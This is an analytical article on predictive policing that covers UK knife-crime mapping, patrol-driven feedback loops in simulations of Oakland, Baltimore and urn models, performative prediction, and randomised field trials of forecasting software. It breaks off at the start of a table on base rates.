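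Police recorded 50,430 knife crimes in the year to September 2025. Even if each had fallen in a different hexagon, they would have filled only 3.4 per cent of the map. The Home Office calls the concentration of knife crime stark because all recorded offences fall in under 2.5 per cent of the hexagons, but that statistic is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

Modelling by Davies and colleagues, whose work the crime-map programme funds, is more informative. They estimated that if police and councils tackled the underlying problems in 420 priority hexagons and cut crime there by 35 per cent, a figure from earlier research, knife crime across England and Wales would fall by about 2.5 per cent and street crime by about 14 per cent. The first estimate implies that these hexagons, which cover 0.03 per cent of the map, contain about 7 per cent of knife crime. That is a high concentration, but about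 93 per cent of knife crime happens elsewhere, and the government wants to halve the total within a decade.

The new map is meant to add data from councils and social services to police records. UKRI, the state research funder, also wants to link health, education and online data. The first four projects cover hotspots, networks of offenders and the influence of online behaviour on street violence. Besides the initial £4 million, the government has provisionally set aside £15 million over three years to improve crime mapping, including with AI.

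Ministers had promised prototypes by April 2026. That month UKRI's *£50m research and innovation programme to make Britain's streets safer* announced a second phase to develop the national map, with local pilots that aim to cut the crimes they target by 30 per cent. In late July UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* still gave 2030 as the deadline for the map. UKRI had spent £3.5 million on 27 projects, some on violence against women and girls. The finished work it listed was a dashboard about safety in parks, a training simulation for police and a study of chatbots' role in abuse, none of which forecasts crime across the country.

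A public prototype exists for the mapping, but not for the prediction. Safer Streets' *Crime Concentration Explorer* (2025), from the Leeds team, began with three years of public data for West Yorkshire, and the team has since processed about 18 million incidents from across England and Wales. Public data give only the month and broad category of each crime, so the explorer used weapons possession as a stand-in for knife crime. Possession is a poor substitute because it often comes to light when police search someone, and the Home Office leaves it out of its own measure of knife crime for this reason. The police records behind the national map should avoid the problem. Any forecasting model can be tested against the existing hexagon counts by checking whether the places it predicts contain more of next month's knife crime than last year's worst hexagons do.

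## How patrols shape the data that direct the next patrols

PredPol took its formula from seismology, but critics of the software have contrasted how earthquakes and crimes are recorded, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Seismographs around the world detect a tremor wherever it happens, while an officer can discover a drug sale only on the street where she is patrolling, so what she adds to the records depends on where the forecast sent her. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), from the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, calls a feedback loop *runaway* if police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

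### Drug patrols in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland. They worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that uses statistics to study human rights violations.

They first needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They started with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents built from census data to match the city's make-up. They then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many of these residents used illegal drugs and how many users lived in each square of a grid. The estimates varied mainly with population density. In the police records, two clusters around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

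Lum and Isaac then used the algorithm to forecast each day of 2011 from earlier police records, and counted how often it flagged each square. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

The simulated patrols in this result added nothing to the records, so the algorithm only passed on the pattern already in them, and there was no feedback loop. To create one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers find more crime where they spend more time. Whenever the algorithm targeted a square, they raised the number of crimes recorded there that day by 20 per cent and kept the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted squares and elsewhere then grew wider than it did without the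 extra crimes. Nobody had measured the 20 per cent, so the simulation is better evidence of how a loop would work than of how strong it would be.

Some readers objected that people do not always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65 per cent of the police incidents involved possession, and that research finds most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. This only partly answers the objection, since a nightclub is not the user's home. But the objection does not affect the simulated loop, which relies only on police records. More fundamentally, the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes.

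### Two districts and one officer

Ensign and colleagues asked where such a loop leads in the long run. They modelled one officer and two districts with an urn of coloured balls, which mathematicians use to represent self-reinforcing processes. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in district A, and each black ball for a crime recorded in district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. If she discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

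The officer in this model has no prejudices and finds crime at the true rate in whichever district she visits. Ensign and colleagues chose these conditions so that any distortion must come from the feedback loop.

Suppose that a visit to either district has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. The officer should then divide her time equally, but drawing from the urn does not correct an unequal split. If 60 per cent of the balls are red, on average 60 per cent of her visits will be to A and 60 per cent of the new balls will be red, so the imbalance persists. Chance moves the share of red balls up and down while there are few balls, but each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills, and it eventually settles.

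The long-run split of patrols between the two districts is random, and the probabilities depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The crime rate affects only how fast the urn fills. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, district A will usually end up with between 50 and 70 per cent.

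Now suppose that a visit turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. If A's current share of the balls is x, its expected share of the new balls is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When x is 50 per cent, A's share of the new balls is 47.6 per cent, which is its true share of the crime (10 out of 21). When x is 47.6 per cent, A's share of the new balls is 45.2 per cent. The share of new balls is below x whenever x is between 0 and 100 per cent, so A's share of the urn tends to keep falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at zero, with all patrols going to B, even though B has only a tenth more crime. The difference in crime affects the urn twice, since B yields more balls per visit and those extra balls bring it more visits.

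The proof does not establish how long this takes. By a rough calculation from the same model, if an officer starts with 100 records for each district and makes one visit a day, A's share would take about 370 years to fall from 50 to 40 per cent. With crime rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the same fall would take about 500 days. The drift would be faster in a force with many officers, because they would collect records faster, or with software that discards old records. Even so, when two districts are nearly alike, the theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of the drift than for predicting what a police force would see within a few years.

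### Adding reports from the public

Police data usually include crimes that residents report, and residents of both districts can report crimes wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues therefore give discovered incidents a weight w and reported incidents the remaining weight, 1 − w. If A's share of the balls is x, the average number of balls added in a day is

- for district A: w·dA·x + (1 − w)·rA
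- for district B: w·dB·(1 − x) + (1 − w)·rB

Here dA and dB are the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime, and rA and rB are the rates at which residents report it. The urn settles when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the balls already there. This condition gives a quadratic equation. If B is the district where officers discover more crime, the solution between 0 and 1 is

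x = ν − √(ν² − (1 − w)·rA / Δ)

where Δ = w(dB − dA) and ν = ½ + (1 − w)(rA + rB) / (2Δ).

If crime rates are 10 per cent in district A and 30 per cent in district B, and discoveries and reports both match these rates and have equal weight, then Δ is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and ν is 0.5 + 0.2/0.2 = 1.5. The number under the root is 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75, and its square root is about 1.323, so x is 0.177. District A gets 17.7 per cent of the patrols, although it has 25 per cent of the crime.

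With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, equal weights give A 46.4 per cent of the patrols instead of 47.6, an error too small for most commanders to notice. The error grows if discoveries make up more of the data:

| Weight on discoveries | A's patrols, crime rates 10% and 30% | A's patrols, crime rates 10% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (A's true share of crime) | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 24.0% | 47.5% |
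| 50% | 17.7% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once residents' reports count, the starting number of balls no longer affects the long-run split, and neither district can lose all its patrols while its residents keep reporting crimes. The 10 per cent row is probably the most realistic for burglary or robbery, because police learn of these crimes mostly from victims and witnesses, while drug possession belongs near the bottom of the table.

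### Discounting discoveries from heavily patrolled districts

Ensign and colleagues propose a fix that discards some discoveries before they reach the software. The chance of keeping a discovery equals the share of patrols that went to the other district.

Suppose the officer spends 90 of 100 days in A and 10 in B, and has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a crime on each day in either district. On average, she discovers 18 crimes in A and 2 in B, which makes A look nine times as dangerous as B. The repair keeps 10 per cent of A's discoveries and 90 per cent of B's, an average of 1.8 from each, so the districts look equally dangerous. If A had twice as much crime as B, she would discover 36 crimes there and the repair would keep 3.6, twice as many as from B. All reports from residents stay in the data because the patrols did not produce them.

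This wastes a lot of information. In the example, the force throws away about 16 of its 20 discoveries. A variant keeps them all but gives each one less weight the more often officers visit the district. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to responses from groups they have oversampled.

Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. Each simulated urn began with 609 balls for the district with the most police records and 7 for a randomly chosen district, although the health survey's estimates put only 61 per cent of the pair's drug crime in the first district. When only discovered crimes updated the urns, they eventually sent every patrol to the first district. With the repair, they settled at about the right share. The team then applied the same filter to the data going into PredPol's algorithm, which they retrained daily on the previous 180 days. In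 300 simulated runs of a year each, the original forecasts varied widely from run to run. The repaired forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct share.

A real police force might struggle to meet the conditions for this repair. It would have to record which incidents its officers discovered and where they had patrolled. It would also have to send officers to every district occasionally, because no weighting can recover incidents from a district they never visit. The urn model does this by picking districts at random, but PredPol marks only the top-ranked boxes.

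The repair also relies on residents reporting crime equally well everywhere, since discounting the crimes officers discover does not correct the reports. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail where reporting is uneven, as it is in Bogotá. Their model keeps crime rates fixed, so patrols never deter anyone. If patrols in B did prevent crime there, officers would discover less and the loop would be weaker.

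### Simulated patrols in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues replaced the two imaginary districts with Baltimore's neighbourhoods and treated the city's police records as the true crimes. They compared PredPol's method with two hotspot maps made by kernel density estimation, one using the past month of records and the other using a longer history that began with a year of records. They tested the methods in eight settings, which combined three choices: 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data from only the crimes that officers discovered or also from a random 40 per cent of crimes that residents report. They ran each method 20 times in each setting, with each run covering 300 days from 1 January 2019.

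Every simulated day, the software distributed the officers among neighbourhoods, where one officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime and two had a 75 per cent chance between them. Detected crimes, along with any reported ones, went into the records used for the next day's forecast.

PredPol's method detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' average shares of officers in five settings, and the smallest gap in officers relative to crime in six. The long-term map usually had the widest racial gap.

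The trends were less favourable to PredPol. Patrols became more unequal between individual neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the long-term map. PredPol's bias grew fastest on most measures, although the racial gap in average shares of officers usually grew fastest with the one-month map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six settings. A longer simulation might therefore have ranked the methods differently. The team stopped at 300 days because over a longer period they could not have separated the feedback loop's effects from real changes in crime.

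The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. In the latter case, the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton, both mostly white. The bias also grew less steadily than in the urn model. When residents began reporting more crime in a new area, officers moved there and the racial gap sometimes shrank for a while.

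Semsar and colleagues treat recorded crimes as if they were all crimes, use the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood, and leave out deterrence. Their 50 per cent chance of detection also looks far too high for most offences. Feedback loops in a real city should therefore be slower than the simulated ones, at least for crimes that police learn about mainly from victims. The comparison between the three methods is more useful than the simulated speeds, because all three ran under the same assumptions.

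### Hotspots from random crime

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, tested whether a feedback loop could start without any bias in the original records. They scattered simulated crimes at random over 1,600 cells, so that no cell was more dangerous than another, and refitted PredPol's formula every day. A crime in a cell with little police attention had about a 30 per cent chance of entering the records. They made this chance rise with the predicted crime rate, to imitate officers finding more crime where the software sent them.

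Some cells had a few more crimes than others by luck. Those cells attracted more police attention, which produced more records and higher forecasts. By the tenth day, the cells were separating into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still evenly spread.

The separation did not appear when police attention made little difference to recording. When the team removed the effect of patrols on the records in a small test, PredPol's formula usually classified the crimes correctly as random background. Another test used realistic, much lower crime counts based on English police data and was inconclusive. One of the simulations that produced a loop averaged ten crimes per cell per day, far more than a normal city block has. A real loop would therefore probably take much longer than ten days to appear.

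Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. Chapman and colleagues blame the choice of model. PredPol's formula assumes that one crime leads to others nearby, so it can treat a chance cluster of crimes as the start of a hotspot. Akpinar and colleagues blame the data, because two different models made similar errors in their Bogotá simulation. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the hotspots Chapman and colleagues found could instead come from limited patrols. If only ten areas can have officers, those ten will soon have more recorded crime than the rest, even if the model ranked every area equally.

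The point about limited patrols does not seem to fit Chapman and colleagues' description, in which recording rises gradually with the forecast across the grid. But Semsar and colleagues make a better objection to the test without patrols. That test changed the data but not the model, and the hotspots disappeared, which is evidence that the model was not their only cause. Ensign and colleagues' urn model supports this objection because it has no aftershocks and still produces runaway feedback.

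The most likely explanation is that a feedback loop needs only records that depend on where police go and a rule that sends police where the records are. The formula and the number of officers affect how fast and where the loop grows. In Baltimore, the patterns varied with the method applied to the same records, and the patterns from PredPol's method also varied with the type of crime.

### The vendor's reply

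PredPol's defence that it left out drug offences and arrests answers the criticism about feedback loops better than the one about uneven reporting. Brian MacDonald, its chief executive, said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company avoided drug crime because enforcement can vary between neighbourhoods and officers. In the urn model, the two exclusions would bring the weight on discoveries close to zero and almost eliminate the loop. The defence is therefore a good answer to the claim that PredPol's own product would have behaved as the Oakland simulation did.

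Lum replied for HRDAG that the study made a general point about police data. She and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare the police records with health surveys. The records also included incidents that led to no arrest. At the time, the National Institute of Justice was running a forecasting competition that required entrants to predict drug crime from police data, so the danger extended beyond one company's product. Not every police force excluded arrests. Akpinar and colleagues note that the model police in Shreveport tested in 2012 counted recent juvenile arrests in each cell.

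Lum is only partly right to argue that reports from residents would also cause this problem because reporting varies between neighbourhoods. Uneven reporting sends patrols to the wrong places, but the error does not reinforce itself unless patrols change how willing residents are to report. Patrols might do this by building or destroying trust, but none of the simulations includes this effect.

Excluding arrests and drug offences does not remove every incident that officers discover themselves, because an officer who comes across an assault will record it under a category the software uses. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a study of police AI in Britain, gives stop and search as an example of a way officers discover offences that nobody has reported. Knife possession is one such offence, which is why the Home Office's knife-crime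 measure leaves it out.

### Evidence from real patrols

Ensign and colleagues proved that a runaway feedback loop occurs in an urn model that counts only the crimes patrols discover. The results from Oakland, Baltimore and the random grid come from simulated patrols, and none of these studies tested whether a real police force's patrols distorted its later forecasts. FRA also simulated policing and says that it did not analyse real-world systems.

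Field trials can help show whether patrols generate new records, which is one step of the loop. In Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that the forecasting model did not count arrests, and so few could hardly have changed a forecast even if it had. The model used emergency calls and selected offences, but not drug crime. Officers patrolled both chronic and temporary hotspots, and no temporary hotspot had patrols more than 15 per cent of the time over the year, which spread police attention more widely across the city. Vendors can fairly cite this trial as an example of forecasting with little risk of a loop, but it is weaker evidence about forces whose officers are under pressure to make stops and arrests.

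A Los Angeles trial by researchers affiliated with PredPol found more arrests in predicted locations, but no more than the higher crime rate there would explain. Extra arrests could create a feedback loop if they were used in the next forecast, but PredPol said it excluded arrest data.

A police force could test for the whole feedback loop by logging every patrol, noting whether officers discovered each incident or someone reported it, and setting patrol levels in some areas at random. If discoveries rose with extra patrols while victims' reports stayed level, the patrols would probably be affecting the records more than the amount of crime. The force could then check whether the software's forecasts also rose in the areas with extra patrols.

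## Testing a forecast that the police act on

A crime forecast is harder to check than a weather forecast, which does not affect the weather. Police act on a crime forecast, and their patrols can change both how much crime happens and how much of it is recorded.

### Prevention and discovery

Suppose software predicts 100 burglaries in a district next year, and 100 would happen there without extra patrols. The police send extra patrols, which prevent 30 burglaries, and victims report the other 70. The forecast was correct, but it now looks 43 per cent too high. If the police retrain the software on the 70, the district's estimated risk will fall, the patrols will go elsewhere, and some of the burglaries may come back.

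Discovered incidents have the opposite effect and raise the recorded count. Suppose the software predicts 100 drug offences in a district where officers on their usual rounds would have recorded 60. Extra patrols find 40 more, so the records show 100. The forecast looks accurate even though it was two thirds too high, and retraining on these records will keep the district near the top of the list.

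The two effects can also cancel out. If patrols prevent 30 burglaries and uncover 30 drug offences, total recorded crime will be the same as it would have been without the patrols. Separate counts of reported and discovered incidents would show the change.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is crime forecasts that direct patrols. Another, from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), is an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then appears to have been wrong.

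Machine learning usually assumes that new cases will come from the same source as the old ones, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with settings θ, and they define two properties:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data from its own use better. Retraining it on those data changes nothing.
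- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data from its own use.

The burglary example shows how retraining can reach a stable model. Suppose the force patrols in proportion to the forecast, so that

burglaries = 100 − 0.3 × forecast

A forecast of 100 leads to 70 burglaries. The force retrains the model, which now forecasts 70, so it patrols less and 79 burglaries occur. The next forecast of 79 leads to 76.3 burglaries, and the numbers soon settle at about 77. From then on the forecast is right every year, but the district has about seven more burglaries a year than it did under the first forecast, which looked badly wrong.

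A stable model may not even have the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues explain why with the example of a biased coin. In a simplified version, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the one with the lowest prediction error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

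If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent, and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time. The optimal model's forecast is further from the actual rate, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188), because the exaggeration pushes the coin further from 50–50 and makes each toss easier to predict. A drug-crime model could lower its error in the same way by exaggerating the differences between streets, if officers then found more offences in the streets it ranked highest.

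Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest error.

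Neither definition takes account of how many burglaries happen. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events towards a particular outcome. Police want to steer events, so they can't judge the software by its accuracy alone.

### When an accurate model does harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a medical example of the difference. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the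 patients it helped most.

In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with treatment, as do 50 of 100 with fast-growing ones. Without treatment, only 30 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so the new policy causes 20 more deaths. A standard measure of the model's accuracy, the *AUC*, is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

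The reverse can also happen. If a hospital used to treat nobody for a heart condition and now treats only the patients a model rates as high-risk, successful treatment will bring their outcomes closer to everyone else's, and the AUC will fall. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine *calibration*. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so those it rates at 20 per cent happen 20 per cent of the time. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has made no difference to patients. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or they have changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Likewise, if 100 burglaries had happened as forecast despite the patrols, the patrols would have prevented none.

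The proofs cover a deliberately simple case of two types of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They also rely on an outcome, such as death, that enters the records whatever the doctors do. In police data, a higher AUC after patrols begin could indicate harm, or only that officers are discovering more offences in the places they visit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Police can run the same test by randomising districts or days.

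### Missing outcomes and preventable crime

Police often don't learn whether a prediction was right. Suppose software flags 100 of the 1,000 people passing through a station as likely to be carrying a knife. Officers search all 100 and find 10 knives, so precision is 10 per cent. Recall is unknown because nobody searched the other 900. If nine of those had knives, the software flagged more than half of the carriers, but if 90 did, it was no better than picking people at random. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which decisions based partly on the prediction determine which outcomes are recorded. Random checks would solve it. A force could easily patrol a few streets at random, but it can hardly search random passengers to test its software.

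Past action also affects the training data. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most medical prediction models learn from records that include patients who had already received the treatment in question. In the same way, a street may have few burglaries because officers have patrolled it for years. A model would rate the street as safe, and burglaries would rise if a commander then withdrew the patrols.

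Even with a perfect estimate of risk, police would not know where they could do the most good. Suppose one district has 100 burglaries a year, mostly inside blocks of flats where passing officers see nothing, and another has 60, mostly through front doors facing the street. The same patrol would prevent five burglaries in the first district and 15 in the second, but police following a risk map would send it to the first. Lists of people at risk have the same weakness, including the one that Chicago's police used in a 2013 pilot to choose whom to refer for help. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated that pilot in *Predictions Put Into Practice*.

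The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt took this reasoning further and argued that targeting a high-crime group can increase total crime. If police move their searches towards one group, its members may offend less, but members of other groups are then less likely to be caught and may offend more. Total crime falls if the targeted group responds more to policing than the others do, and rises if it responds less. In the burglary example, moving the patrol from the second district to the first would prevent five burglaries in the first and allow 15 more in the second. The argument depends on people noticing where the police have gone, and on responses that few researchers have measured.

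### Forecasts that officers did not act on

The simplest way to remove the effect of patrols is a *silent test*, in which researchers record the forecasts but keep them from the officers. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a silent test of PredPol's aftershock formula in two divisions of Kent Police in England, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, on 58 days in early 2013. Each day the formula and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift in each division. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received either the formula's map or the analyst's each day, so the researchers checked the accuracy of the map the officers did not receive.

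The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes. For comparison, it includes a map of the squares with the most crime in the previous seven days.

| | Formula | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The formula beat the analysts in all three places, by more than chance would easily explain. This is the best evidence that it can forecast crime. In Kent, no officer acted on the forecast, so police action could not have affected the result. However, two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

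The formula may also have won simply because it used more data. It used a year of crime records, while the Los Angeles analysts concentrated on recent clusters. In Southwest, 62 per cent of the formula's boxes were still in the same place a month later, compared with 3 per cent of the analyst's. A plain count of the past year's crimes would also have produced stable boxes, but the trial did not include one.

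When officers in Southwest did receive the formula's map, its hit rate fell from 4.7 to 3.9 per cent. Mohler and colleagues expected a fall, since patrols should prevent some of the predicted crimes. But the number of correctly predicted crimes fell from 46 to 38, which could easily be due to chance.

### Software compared with ordinary maps

A trial can show whether forecasting software reduces crime more than a cheaper map only if officers spend similar time patrolling with each. Mohler and colleagues attempted such a trial in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. It covered 510 test days, counting each division's days separately. For each of these days, a random draw decided whether officers received a map made by the formula or one made by an analyst. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They patrolled the boxes marked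 on the map whenever they had time to spare.

The team then compared each day's crime with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On days with the formula's map, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 per cent. A rough calculation from the published margin of error gives a range of 1 to 14 per cent. On analyst days, the estimated reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant.

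The 7.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would normally provide, because the trial randomly assigned the maps but not the time officers spent patrolling. Officers patrolled the boxes between emergency calls, so a day with a lot of crime may have left them less time to patrol. Days with more patrol time would then tend to have less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

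Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem, and the difference almost disappears. Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 days with the formula's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 on 117 days with the formula's map and 986 on 117 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the formula's map and 8.9 with the analyst's.

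The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, so these counts don't prove that the formula was useless. If the formula prevented 4 per cent more crime than the analysts did, a trial would need roughly 10,000 crimes on each kind of day to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Los Angeles trial had about 2,000. Two of the original researchers and a colleague later accepted that the data were too imprecise to show that the formula had reduced crime more than the analysts had.

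Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make that concession in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, which uses the same trial to compare arrests by race. The proportions of arrested people who were Black, Latino and white were similar on days when the formula chose the boxes and days when analysts did, both across each division and inside the boxes. Arrests in the formula's boxes were about double those in the analysts' boxes, but the total for each division stayed level or fell slightly.

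This is useful evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the formula's did not quickly change who was arrested. The comparison cannot show whether the arrests were fair, because a bias present on both kinds of day would not appear in it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Semsar and colleagues add that the study did not cover where police concentrate after long use of the software, when a feedback loop would have had time to develop.

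Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a similar comparison in 2012 using its own forecasting model. RAND, an American research organisation, published the results in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014). The researchers paired six police districts by their crime trends and randomly chose one from each pair to use the model. The model's maps marked blocks where it forecast at least a 40 per cent chance of a property crime in the coming month. The other three districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols.

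Over seven months, the researchers found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. Six districts were too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the patrols did not go as planned. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the monthly hours officers spent on the project fell by more than 60 per cent.

Two of the forecast districts had 35 per cent less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, a statistically significant difference. They shared a commander, who picked keen officers and had them question people about local burglaries. The third forecast district used the same type of map but different tactics, and its crime did not change significantly. The policing is therefore a more likely cause of the early fall than the map, but this comparison involves only two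 commanders, so the fall could have other causes. The predicted blocks changed so little that analysts switched from rerunning the model weekly to rerunning it monthly.

### The effect of the patrols

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared ways for police to act on a forecast. They used HunchLab forecasting software to pick three boxes on the map each day in each of 20 police districts, and randomly divided the districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the boxes at the start of their shift. The second group also assigned a marked car to the boxes, and the third also assigned an unmarked car. The fourth group policed as usual and did not see the forecasts.

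During three months of daytime shifts in 2015, the districts with marked cars had 31 per cent fewer property crimes in and around the boxes than expected under usual policing. The margin of error ran from a 73 per cent fall to a 78 per cent rise. The other two approaches showed no benefit. In a second phase, covering violent crime on winter evenings, the districts with marked cars had 24 per cent more crime than expected, but the numbers were so small that this result also means little.

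The 31 per cent figure is encouraging for visible patrols but is weak evidence about the software, because no group sent marked cars to boxes from an ordinary map. The five districts where police did not receive the forecasts provide a limited test of accuracy. In those districts, the predicted boxes and the squares around them covered about 7 per cent of the area and contained 14 per cent of the property crime (68 of 489 offences). That is only twice what chance would give, though the trial's rules put HunchLab at a disadvantage by requiring three boxes a day even in quiet districts. On about 40 per cent of days, a district had no property crime during the shift.

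The Pittsburgh hotspot trial, in which officers made very few arrests, also found that patrols at predicted hotspots prevented serious violence. It too tested the patrols more than the forecast.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found both prevention and discovery in an unnamed American jurisdiction with over a million residents. In November 2019, police there added burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its boxes, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes but did not send them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that police received with similar ones that they did not.

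Sending the boxes to police reduced serious property and violent crime by about three offences per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime had moved to nearby areas. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, probably because officers in the boxes stopped more drivers. The racial gap in arrests also widened, as arrests of white people for serious violence fell and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. This study goes further than the Los Angeles arrest study because it compares boxes with and without police attention, whereas the earlier study compared two maps that both attracted patrols. But the boxes were not assigned at random, so the result depends on the two sets being as alike as Jabri argues.

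The economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni studied software that police in Milan used to link robberies of businesses to the same offenders and predict where they would strike next. Two police forces swapped areas of the city on a fixed rota, and the one with the software solved a larger share of the robberies in its areas than the other did. This is a fairly strong test of the forecasts and the police response together, because the rota prevented either force from choosing the easier areas. It is weaker evidence for burglary maps, because the software followed particular robbers and the police succeeded by catching them.

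## Why most people flagged for a rare crime are false alarms

Police can use a burglary forecast that is usually wrong, because burglary is common and an unneeded patrol does little harm. Terrorist attacks are far rarer, so software that searches a whole population for future attackers will flag mostly harmless people, even if it is rarely wrong about any given person.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a search from the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. In a population of N people, b × N are attackers, and the software flags a share r of them. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless, and the software flags a share f of those. Dividing the flagged attackers by everyone flagged gives the precision, and N cancels out:

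precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are planning attacks, and the software flags 99 per cent of the attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people. Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 are attackers, a precision of just under 1 per cent.

A vendor could truthfully call this software 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 990,000 of the million people correctly. Nearly all of those are harmless people it did not flag. An officer using the list of flagged people needs to know that about 99 per cent of them are not attackers.

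A flag is still strong evidence. The odds that a random person is an attacker are 1 to 9,999, and a flag multiplies them by r / f, which is 99 here, to give 1 to 101. For a flagged person to be as likely to be an attacker as not, the software's false positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, with no loss of recall.

The same software would do well in a group where attackers were common:

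| Attackers in the group | Precision |
|---|---|
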